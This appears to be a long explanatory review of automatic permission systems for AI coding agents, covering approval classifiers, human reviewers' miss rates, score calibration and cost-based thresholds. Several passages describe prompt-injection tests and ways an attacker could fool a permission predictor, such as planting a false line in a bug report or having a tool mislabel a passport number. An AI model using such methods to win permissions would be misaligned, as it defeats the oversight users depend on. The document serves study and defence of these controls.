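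Auto mode has done better against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, it missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

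Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test provides very little evidence about what the classifier adds.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) responded that he wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five, though he cautioned that these samples were small (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

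### Similar modes in other coding agents

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable mode, described in *Auto-review*. Codex works inside a sandbox and must request approval to do anything beyond it. A second agent, the reviewer, answers these requests in place of the user. In a sample of internal work from March 2026, OpenAI found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests, and that 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If both figures describe the same work, about 8% of actions needed review.

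OpenAI also reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. These figures measure convenience, and a reviewer that approved everything would score even better. OpenAI tested safety separately, using some artificial cases because its ordinary work contains too few dangerous actions.

The code editor Cursor runs commands on an approved list immediately and runs others in a sandbox when it can. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* explains that everything else goes to a classifier, which can allow the action, have the agent try another approach or ask the user. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, Cursor's can open files on the user's computer, such as a script that a command is about to run, according to Cursor's documentation. This gives it better evidence about what the command will do, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

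Cursor warns that the classifier can give different results for the same input and describes the mode as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Users who want strict control should approve calls themselves. Alibaba's coding agent Qwen Code also has an auto mode. According to its documentation, *Auto Mode*, fixed rules take priority, so if a rule forbids an action, Qwen Code never consults the classifier.

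### What the 93% approval rate shows

Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure that users of a coding agent approved 93% of its prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, which does not give the number of users or prompts, or the period covered. In August, Anthropic gave a figure of 97%, again without explaining how it had counted.

People often take the 93% as proof that users don't read the prompts. But a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve most of them, because most of an agent's commands are harmless. Suppose a fraction $d$ of prompts are dangerous, users refuse a fraction $c$ of those, and they refuse a fraction $r$ of the safe ones. The approval rate is then

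$$A = (1-d)(1-r) + d(1-c)$$

If one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command, the approval rates of users who catch every dangerous command ($c=1$) and users who catch none ($c=0$) differ by only one percentage point, so an approval rate of 93% is compatible with either.

Anthropic's August post reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The higher rate for plans may not reflect closer attention to safety, because people can reject a plan when they just want the work done differently. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and the actions in those sessions would not count towards an approval rate.

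The most useful evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode had missed.

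These results are strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands, although the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. The comparison also favours the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous and the classifier is weakest at judging whether the user has authorised something. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

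Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Asking them about only those changes should help, since the testers did worse as they saw more prompts. But even early in a session, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts probably won't be enough to make people review them carefully.

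## What a confidence score means

Claude Code's auto mode gives a yes or a no, but the predictors of task need and user consent give scores. A score of 0.9 doesn't always mean that nine in ten such predictions are right, and some scores can't be read that way because they aren't probabilities.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Let $S$ be the score for a permission, and let $Y$ be 1 if the task needs the permission and 0 if it doesn't. The predictor is calibrated if, for every score $s$,

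$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s$$

Under the user-consent standard, $Y$ is 1 if the user would allow the permission. The same scores can be calibrated under one standard and badly miscalibrated under another.

Few predictions share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins and compare each bin's average score $\bar s_b$ with the share $\bar y_b$ that turned out positive. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions $n_b$ out of the total $N$:

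$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b - \bar s_b\big|$$

Ten bins are common. This invented example has 200 predictions in five:

| Score | Predictions | Average score | Share the task needed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

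The ECE is (100 × 0.03 + 30 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.12) / 200, or 0.083. That looks small because half the predictions are easy refusals in the lowest bin. A system that grants every permission scored above 0.8 depends only on the highest bin. The scores in that bin imply two or three over-grants in 30 predictions, but there are six.

Real models can differ in the same way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured an overall error of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, while Gemini's was still 0.12. A threshold that accepted only the most confident answers would have worked much better for GPT-5.2.

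Good calibration isn't enough to make a score useful, either. Users allowed 69.3% of the requests in Wu and colleagues' test, so a program that scored every request 0.693 would have had an ECE of zero without distinguishing between any of them. Researchers measure the ability to distinguish cases with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

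### Where the number comes from

Noyan's RoBERTa classifier is trained with cross-entropy loss. Without weighting, this loss is lowest on average when the score equals the true probability. With enough data, a classifier trained on the unweighted loss should therefore give roughly calibrated scores, at least on requests like those in the training set.

Haiku and o3-mini write their confidence as text, and nothing in how they produce the number ensures that it matches how often they are right. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that these scores are reliable, and their own results allow a partial check. When the combined predictor stated a confidence above 0.91, it was right 94.4% of the time. Its average score for those predictions was between 0.91 and 1, so the gap between score and accuracy is at most about six points. That is a good match for one range of scores, but the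 range covers only a quarter of the requests. The overall accuracy implies that the predictor was right about 82% of the time on the rest.

Collaborative filtering reached its best accuracy, 95.8%, at a "confidence threshold" of 3.17. Wu and colleagues define this threshold, which is not a probability, as the distance between two cut-offs, one chosen to reduce wrongful grants and the other to reduce wrongful denials. Requests that score between the two get no automatic decision. The scale is arbitrary because the scores come from multiplying two lists of numbers. Doubling every number in both lists would turn 3.17 into 12.68 without changing any decisions.

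PRISM's router outputs what look like probabilities, and they add up to one, but they apply to roles rather than individual tools. If a role gets 0.99, the task almost certainly belongs to that role by the router's estimate, but this is little evidence that the task needs all ten or so of the role's tools. If the router is split evenly between two roles that both include the tool for reading files, there is still little doubt that the agent should get that tool. Luo and colleagues report that the router's top probability fell below their threshold in 6.8% of sessions. They give the router's accuracy but not its calibration.

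Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, built a confidence score from other people's answers. They studied owners of smart speakers and similar assistants, and put each preference on a scale from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval). The prediction for a user is the average answer of the most similar users, and its confidence is

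$$\text{conf} = 1 - \rho\,\min(\bar d, 1) - \mu\,\min(\sigma, 1), \qquad \rho + \mu = 1$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average separation between the user and the similar users. The separation between two people is the sum of the differences between their answers to the questions they have in common. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the similar users disagree about the preference being predicted, and the weights $\rho$ and $\mu$ set the importance of the two parts.

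In a test on survey data from 1,737 people, predictions with higher confidence had smaller errors, and the rank correlation between confidence and error was between −0.63 and −0.74. The researchers chose the weights that made this correlation strongest, so the figures probably make it look slightly stronger than it is. The best weights put between 85% and 100% on agreement among the similar users, so once the method had picked those users, it hardly mattered how similar they were.

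A rank correlation shows that the scores are in roughly the right order, but not what any score means. Suppose $\rho = 0$, and a share $p$ of the similar users totally approve while the rest totally disapprove. The formula then becomes

$$\text{conf} = 1 - 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If nine in ten similar users approve, the confidence is only 0.4, although a prediction of "approve" would be right about 90% of the time. The formula also doesn't account for the number of similar users. In the researchers' worked example, one similar user, matched on a single earlier answer, gives a confidence of 1, though their experiments required at least five similar users.

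One version of the method uses the confidence to decide when a prediction becomes a rule. The device permits sharing if the predicted preference is at least $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\text{conf}$, and prohibits it if the preference is at most $-1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\text{conf}$. With a confidence of 0.4, these limits are about 0.73 and −0.87, so prohibiting requires a stronger preference than permitting. If nine in ten similar users approve, the predicted preference is 0.8 and the device permits sharing. If nine in ten disapprove, the preference is −0.8, which isn't low enough for a prohibition, so the device has no rule and must do something else, such as ask the user.

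### How training changes the score

The extra weight that keeps a classifier from neglecting rare permissions also changes what its scores mean. If a positive example counts $w$ times and the true probability is $p$, the expected loss for a score $s$ is

$$-\,w\,p\log s - (1-p)\log(1-s)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the score that minimises the loss, and solving for $p$ recovers the probability behind a given score:

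$$s = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}, \qquad p = \frac{s}{s + w(1-s)}$$

| Score | True probability if $w = 2$ | True probability if $w = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

With a weight of 10, a permission that scores 0.8 is more likely to be unnecessary than necessary. Weighting doesn't affect the order of the scores for a single permission, but it does affect comparisons between permissions. If one has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 10, a shared threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a 67% chance that the first is needed and only a 29% chance that the second is. The rarer permission is therefore granted at a lower probability of need, which is backwards if it is also the more dangerous one.

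The table illustrates the effect of weighting but doesn't measure Noyan's classifier, which used weights of up to 10. The formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited data. Training for forty passes over 500 requests can also push scores towards 0 and 1, which is a different distortion from weighting. About 90% of RoBERTa's grants, averaged over the permissions, were correct at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so most of them can't have had true probabilities near 0.09.

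Other training choices can make a model too cautious. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state the probability $c$ that they would finish a task. The basic reward was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success. On average, this reward is highest when $c$ equals the true probability. One version added a bonus of $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$ to keep the agent from collapsing onto 0% and 100%. Maximising the sum gives

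$$c = \frac{2p + 0.4}{2.8}$$

so an agent with a 90% chance of success earns the most by stating 79%. A threshold of 0.8 would reject it.

### Stated confidence in recent tests

Language models vary a lot in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured errors of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than any of the models. Anthropic's Sonnet models improved with each version, from 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 4.5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

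Newer models can still be very overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 100 in an agentic question-answering test. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers at 90 or above, with an average rating of 98.5, and got 82.9% of them right. In a harder condition with buried evidence, it rated 118 answers at 90 or above and five lower. Four of those five were wrong, so a low rating was a useful warning. But 22 of the 118 confident answers were also wrong, and any threshold of 90 or below would have accepted all 22.

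Agents' forecasts about whole tasks have been worse. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, and asked a second agent built on the same model to estimate the chance of success. After reading the finished code, it gave these estimates:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | ECE | AUROC |
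|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The estimates made before any work began are the most relevant to permission prediction, because a predictor also has to estimate before the work starts. They were also badly calibrated, with errors of 0.35, 0.77 and 0.38. Gemini's average estimate was 99%. The AUROCs for these estimates were slightly higher (0.53 to 0.64), but with only 100 tasks the improvement could be chance. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of checking correctness reduced the calibration error for all three models, but it remained between 0.24 and 0.53.

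Tools can make overconfidence worse or better. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues' *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports a pilot in which a 3-billion-parameter model from about 2024 answered questions with and without tools. The researchers compared its confidence on questions that it got wrong every time. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without tools to 95% after training with a search tool. On one set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 88% after training with a code interpreter. The researchers attribute the difference to search results being noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. If this also holds for permission predictors, letting one read documents before it decides could make it more confident in its mistakes. But the pilot tested only one small model, and its confidence in wrong answers remained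 high even with the code interpreter.

Training can reduce calibration error. For Hathidara's agent, which did household tasks in a text-based simulation, the error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Each version of the training was run only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to luck.

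None of these tests covered permissions. An agent can misjudge its chance of fixing a bug and still know that it needs to read the code, so permission scores could be better than these results suggest. They could also be worse for a whole set of permissions. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, argue that methods designed for single answers don't suit agents, partly because errors accumulate over many steps. Errors can also accumulate across permissions. If an agent predicts that a task needs three permissions, each with a calibrated score of 0.9, and the errors are independent, the chance that the task needs all three is $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

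### Correcting scores on held-out data

The usual way to correct a score is to collect labelled cases that the predictor never trained on and fit a simple function from scores to outcomes. Platt scaling uses

$$s' = \sigma(a z + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z$ is the original score before it became a probability, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the held-out cases. It can turn an arbitrary score, such as the one from collaborative filtering, into an estimated probability. It can also undo the effect of class weighting. In the ideal case above, $a = 1$ and $b = -\log w$ give back the true probability exactly.

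Platt scaling with a positive $a$ keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve a predictor's ability to tell cases apart. Kaddour and colleagues report that it reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's error from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 achieved with the bug-hunting prompt. They don't say whether they fitted it on separate tasks. An error of 0.01 is smaller than one would expect from chance variation on 100 fresh tasks, so they may have tested it on the tasks they used for fitting. Even if the correction worked on new tasks, the AUROC would remain 0.58. Most corrected scores would be fairly close to the 35% average, and few if any would pass a threshold of 0.9.

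The correction is valid only if the held-out cases resemble future requests and have correct labels. It also needs many cases near the threshold. If a bin has 100 predictions and 90 are right, the true rate could plausibly be several points higher or lower. Rare permissions are a particular problem, because a test set of 100 requests may include only five that need a given permission.

To show that over-grants are rare takes more data than people often expect. Suppose the system makes $n$ independent grants at a threshold fixed in advance, and none of them is an over-grant. If the true over-grant rate is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^n$. Rates for which that chance is below 5% can be ruled out at 95% confidence, which leaves

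$$r \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 grants include no over-grants, the upper limit on the over-grant rate is just under 1%. A single over-grant among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000 grants with no over-grants.

These cases have to be independent. Twenty requests with 15 permission decisions each don't count as 300 independent cases, because one misread request can cause several errors. Hathidara similarly warns that all the steps of an agent's attempt share one outcome, so treating them as separate understates the uncertainty. The labels must also have a lower error rate than the over-grant rate being tested for. If more than 1% of the labels are wrong, testing against them can't establish an over-grant rate below 1%.

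### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold directly from held-out cases without first turning the scores into probabilities. It works with any score, including a distance or a role probability, as long as raising the threshold never adds errors. Take $n$ labelled requests, and let $k(\theta)$ be the number on which the system would over-grant at least one permission at threshold $\theta$. For a target rate $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold for which

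$$\frac{k(\theta) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The chance of an over-grant on the next request is then at most $\alpha$. With 300 requests, the threshold may allow up to 14 over-grants for a target of 5%, or up to 2 for a target of 1%. The added 1 counts the next request as an over-grant, which compensates for choosing the threshold on a limited sample.

The mathematical guarantee requires the old and new requests to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent requests from one unchanging source meet this condition. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples that the organisation might have collected, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that does worse than the target. Because the guarantee is an average, 99 requests without an over-grant are enough for a 1% target here, while the earlier bound needed about 300 cases to give 95% confidence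 in one particular threshold.

A system can meet the target by granting nothing, since the method limits over-grants but doesn't limit false denials. The limit also applies to the share of over-grants among all requests, so if most requests lead to no grant, over-grants could be rare among requests but common among grants. The basic method can't directly control the rate among grants, because raising the threshold can increase that rate if it removes proportionally more correct grants than wrong ones.

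An average can also hide large differences between people or kinds of data. A 5% over-grant rate could come from almost no errors on playlists and frequent errors on payment details. Separate guarantees for each kind of data would need separate held-out samples, and examples of rare permissions are scarce.

### When tasks, tools or models change

Both recalibration and conformal risk control assume that future cases will resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the classifier correctly scores `database_read` at 0.2 for "fix the failing build". The company then moves its build settings into the database, and 60% of the repairs now need access. The score remains 0.2 because the wording of the request hasn't changed.

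Luo and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM assumes a stable mix of tasks. They expect new kinds of task to produce more low-confidence cases, which the user would then have to decide. That is safer than acting on a wrong prediction, but new tasks may not always produce low confidence. The router's probabilities add up to one even when a task fits none of its roles, and a few familiar words could lead it to assign a high probability to the wrong role. Users' preferences can also change, for example when they stop trusting a company they used to share data with.

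A new model can invalidate an old correction even if the new model is better calibrated. On *ConfidenceBench*, the calibration error was 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.07 for Opus 4.6, so a correction fitted to the older model's scores could easily overcorrect the newer one's. Noyan points out that changing Haiku's prompt or its six examples can shift its behaviour, and that its provider can update the model without telling the organisation that relies on it. RoBERTa avoids this problem because its saved weights always give the same request the same score, but the requests it receives can still change.

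Further training can reverse how a signal relates to success. Hathidara also measured token entropy, which is low when a model assigns most of the probability to a few possible next tokens. Before training, low entropy predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did. After training, its AUROC fell to 0.40 in one environment and 0.43 in another, so entropy tended to be lower on attempts that failed. A threshold set before training would then have favoured the attempts more likely to fail.

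### Deliberately misleading requests

Calibration describes average accuracy over requests that nobody chose to fool the predictor. If 1% of ordinary grants above a threshold are mistakes, an attacker can search for requests in that 1% and send only those. Noyan expects the classifier to over-grant when someone has tampered with the task description, and calls trust in the classifier the strongest assumption in the design.

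A score can be wrong even when the predictor works as intended. Suppose an attacker adds a line to a bug report saying that the repair requires a comparison with the customer table, and the line ends up in the task description. Most legitimate requests with such a line do need the database, so a high score for `database_read` is usually correct. Here it is wrong because the line is false, and training on more legitimate examples would only raise the score.

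Wu and colleagues suggest that acting only on high-confidence predictions can make their system more robust. They also argue that collaborative filtering offers some protection, because it ignores a request's wording once the request has been matched to a known type of data. Both measures should help with requests that are merely unclear, but an attacker can write a clear but false request, or have a tool describe a passport number as a booking reference. The system would then look up the user's preference for booking references, which may well be "always share", and could release the passport number with high confidence.

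## Setting the threshold

The right threshold for granting a permission depends on how harmful it would be to grant it wrongly or deny it wrongly. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a 90% chance that a task needs a permission may be enough to let the agent read the company's internal documents, but not enough to let it open the customer database.

### From costs to a threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the task needs the permission, $G$ the average cost of an over-grant and $D$ the average cost of a false denial, both by the task-need standard. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Granting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)G$. Denying has an expected cost of $pD$. Granting is therefore cheaper when

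$$(1-p)\,G < p\,D \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{G}{G+D}$$

With $G = 20$ and $D = 5$, the threshold is $20/25$, or 0.8. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $G$ to $D$, so doubling both doesn't change it.

Most over-grants do no harm because nobody misuses the permission. $G$ is therefore the damage misuse would cause, multiplied by the chance of misuse. If a leak would cost two million dollars and each over-grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one, $G$ is 20 dollars.

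The assumption that correct denials do no harm seems close to the truth. In the test of coding agents by Davidovich and colleagues, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strict security policy for 50 of the tasks. On those tasks, the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% under the policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Adding the option to ask

The system can also ask a person, which costs $A$ for the interruption. If the person always answers correctly, asking costs $A$ whatever the value of $p$. Granting is cheaper than asking when $(1-p)G < A$, and denying is cheaper than asking when $pD < A$. This gives two thresholds:

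$$\text{grant if } p > 1-\frac{A}{G}, \qquad \text{deny if } p < \frac{A}{D}, \qquad \text{ask in between}$$

With $A = 1$ and the same costs as before, the system grants above $1 - 1/20 = 0.95$, denies below $1/5 = 0.20$, and asks in between. At the old threshold of 0.8, granting and denying each have an expected cost of 4, so asking, at a cost of 1, is better. The expected cost of the better automatic decision is highest at that threshold, where it equals $GD/(G+D)$. If $A$ is greater than this, the system should never ask.

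This is a version of Chow's rule (1970), from a branch of statistics called classification with a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the standard form, in which either error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $c$. The classifier answers yes if the probability of yes is above $1-c$, answers no if it is below $c$, and rejects the case in between. Setting $G = D = 1$ and $A = c$ in the formulas above gives the same rule.

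A wider ask band lowers coverage and usually reduces mistakes among the decisions the system keeps. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes measuring accuracy once at each rejection rate, which lets researchers quickly find the best threshold for any new rejection cost. Wu and colleagues chose their thresholds based on error rates instead of costs.

Researchers disagree about how accurate the probabilities have to be. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The 2020 paper replies, in effect, that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability is on. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96.

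That makes the rule less demanding, but mistakes near a threshold still matter. If a permission has a true probability of 0.85 but a score of 0.96, the system grants it with an expected loss of 3, when asking would have had a loss of 1. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. These would suit permissions too, since class weighting distorts their scores by different amounts.

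### Reviewers who approve too much

The calculation changes a lot if the reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose the reviewer approves every request that the task needs, but also wrongly approves half of those it doesn't need. Asking then costs $1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\times 20$, or $1 + 10(1-p)$. Granting is cheaper than asking when

$$20(1-p) < 1 + 10(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.90$$

and denying is cheaper than asking when

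$$5p < 1 + 10(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \tfrac{11}{15} \approx 0.73$$

The ask band shrinks from 0.20–0.95 to about 0.73–0.90, with most of the change at the lower end. When the probability of need is low, nearly every request is unnecessary, and the reviewer may approve one by mistake each time they are asked.

If the reviewer wrongly approves a share $m$ of unneeded requests, the system should deny below $(A+mG)/(D+mG)$ and grant above $1 - A/((1-m)G)$. With the same three costs, this gives:

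| Unneeded requests the reviewer approves | Deny below | Grant above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 17% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

At 75%, the band disappears, and the system does just as well by deciding everything itself. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, 86.4% failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command. With reviewers like that, asking wouldn't be worthwhile at these values, even with a higher $G$. Asking is only worthwhile if $A < (1-m)\,GD/(G+D)$, and $GD/(G+D)$ is always less than $D$. With $D = 5$ and $m = 0.864$, the right-hand side therefore stays below 0.68, but $A$ is 1 for each question. The case for denying a permission without asking gets stronger as the permission gets more dangerous.

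A model can also act as the reviewer. The 17% row uses the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier on 52 overreaching actions, which *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites as evidence that such checks are helpful but imperfect. A classifier's answer costs far less than a person's, but even if it were free, requests scored below about 0.40 shouldn't go to a reviewer with that miss rate, because its wrong approvals would do more harm than the false denials it prevented.

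### Higher thresholds for riskier permissions

Granting `database_read` unnecessarily can do far more damage than granting `file_read_uploaded` unnecessarily, so the two shouldn't share a threshold. Estimating the harm for every permission separately takes a lot of work, so Noyan sets one threshold for each of three risk tiers instead. The recommended thresholds are 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle tier and 0.4 for the safest.

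Rearranging the first formula gives $G/D = \theta/(1-\theta)$. If the scores were true probabilities, these thresholds would mean that an over-grant is 4 times as bad as a false denial in the top tier, 1.5 times as bad in the middle tier, and two-thirds as bad in the bottom tier. But Noyan measures risk by giving the tiers weights of 3, 2 and 1. With those weights and the same top threshold, the middle and bottom thresholds would be 0.73 and 0.57. How strict the thresholds should be on safer permissions therefore depends on which of Noyan's two scales is right, and neither scale comes from an estimate of actual damage.

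*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses risk tiers to decide who checks an action. A low-risk read needs only a narrow token and a log entry. A medium-risk operation needs a check by the server that holds the resource. For high-risk actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, the owner has to approve again. This amounts to setting the top threshold above 1, so no score lets the agent proceed alone.

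A system can also set limits by type of task. *RATION* (2026) sorts past runs into categories and gives each category a list of allowed tools, along with caps on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that write or execute something, and the amount of text the model processes. A request that fits no category gets every available tool and the highest cap found in any category. This lets unusual tasks keep running, but it gives the most freedom to the requests that the system is least able to predict, which are the ones it should ask about under the cost rule.

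### Six settings and two models

Noyan applied six sets of thresholds to the scores from RoBERTa and Haiku, using the same 100 test requests each time. Overshoot is the share of requests for which the predictor grants at least one unneeded permission. Undershoot is the share for which it denies at least one needed permission. Both use the task-need standard, with the dataset's labels as the correct answers.

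The third measure, severity-weighted delta, takes account of how risky the over-grants are:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{k \in E_i} w_k$$

Here $E_i$ is the set of permissions over-granted on request $i$, and $w_k$ is 3, 2 or 1 depending on the permission's tier. The weights of all 15 permissions sum to 31. A delta of 0.42 over 100 requests means 42 points in total, which could come from 14 over-grants in the riskiest tier or 42 in the safest.

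The next table gives the error rates at the thresholds Noyan used for the main comparison (0.7, 0.5 and 0.3). It adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the 100 requests, and includes the word-count classifier at its best threshold:

| Predictor | Overshoot | Undershoot | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 33% (25–43%) | 43% (34–53%) | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 23% (16–32%) | 21% (14–30%) | 0.63 |
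| Haiku | 42% (33–52%) | 11% (6–19%) | 1.12 |

The word-count classifier looks safer than Haiku on delta alone, largely because it denies so many permissions that 43% of tasks lack something they need.

The full sweep shows how far the thresholds can shift the balance. The three numbers separated by slashes are the thresholds for the riskiest, middle and safest tiers, in that order. Precision is the share of grants that were correct, averaged over the permissions.

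| Thresholds | RoBERTa delta | RoBERTa undershoot | RoBERTa precision | Haiku delta | Haiku undershoot | Haiku precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.42 | 27% | 0.941 | 0.67 | 22% | 0.895 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.53 | 21% | 0.915 | 0.91 | 14% | 0.865 |
| 0.7 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.63 | 21% | 0.897 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.842 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.65 | 22% | 0.898 | 1.12 | 11% | 0.848 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.72 | 18% | 0.885 | 1.26 | 11% | 0.816 |
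| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.97 | 16% | 0.832 | 2.88 | 10% | 0.697 |

RoBERTa with a threshold of 0.8 for everything has the lowest residual risk, 0.42, but denies something needed in 27% of tasks (interval 19–36%). Haiku's loosest setting grants everything needed in 90% of tasks (83–94%), but its residual risk is almost seven times as high, at 2.88. Noyan calls these 90% "auto-handled", although no agent attempted the tasks.

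The tiers themselves made little difference. Using thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 0.5 for everything changed RoBERTa's undershoot by one request in 100 and left both of Haiku's main figures the same, perhaps because Haiku gives very few scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose each point of delta adds a loss of $g$ and each task that lacks a needed permission adds a loss of $D$. The best setting is then the one with the smallest loss per request, $\delta g + uD$, where $u$ is the setting's undershoot. From the table, RoBERTa at 0.8 for everything is best when $D$ is less than about $1.8g$. RoBERTa at the recommended thresholds is best from there to about $5.4g$, and one of Haiku's settings is best above that. Haiku's loosest setting is worth using only if $D$ is at least $176g$. If the earlier $G = 20$ applies to the riskiest tier, $g$ is about 6.7, and with $D = 5$ the strictest RoBERTa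 setting is best. The crossover points are rough, since one more failed request in 100 would move some of them a lot.

Before running the experiments, Noyan committed to requiring undershoot below 10% and precision of at least 0.90 for real use. No setting met both conditions. RoBERTa reached the required precision at its two strictest settings, but its undershoot never fell below 16%. Haiku's lowest undershoot was exactly 10%, and its precision never quite reached 0.90.

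The failure is more credible because Noyan set the standard in advance and couldn't relax it after seeing the results. But Noyan chose the recommended thresholds after seeing how they performed on the same 100 requests, so the thresholds would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

The test may also be too noisy to show that any predictor meets the standard. In the check of 60 requests, about 15% had at least one wrong label. If the test requests are similar, even a perfect predictor would appear to be wrong on about 15 of the 100, and some of those errors would count as undershoot. Because the test has only 100 requests, it can show with 95% confidence that undershoot is below 10% only if the predictor undershoots on at most four of them.

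### Why moving the threshold didn't fix it

Lowering a threshold helps only if the missing permissions have scores just below it. At its loosest setting, RoBERTa grants the safest permissions at a score of 0.1 and still denies a needed permission in 16% of tasks. In those tasks, the classifier was badly wrong about at least one permission, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have helped. The last reduction in Haiku's threshold more than doubled its delta, from 1.26 to 2.88, but only one more task in 100 got every permission it needed.

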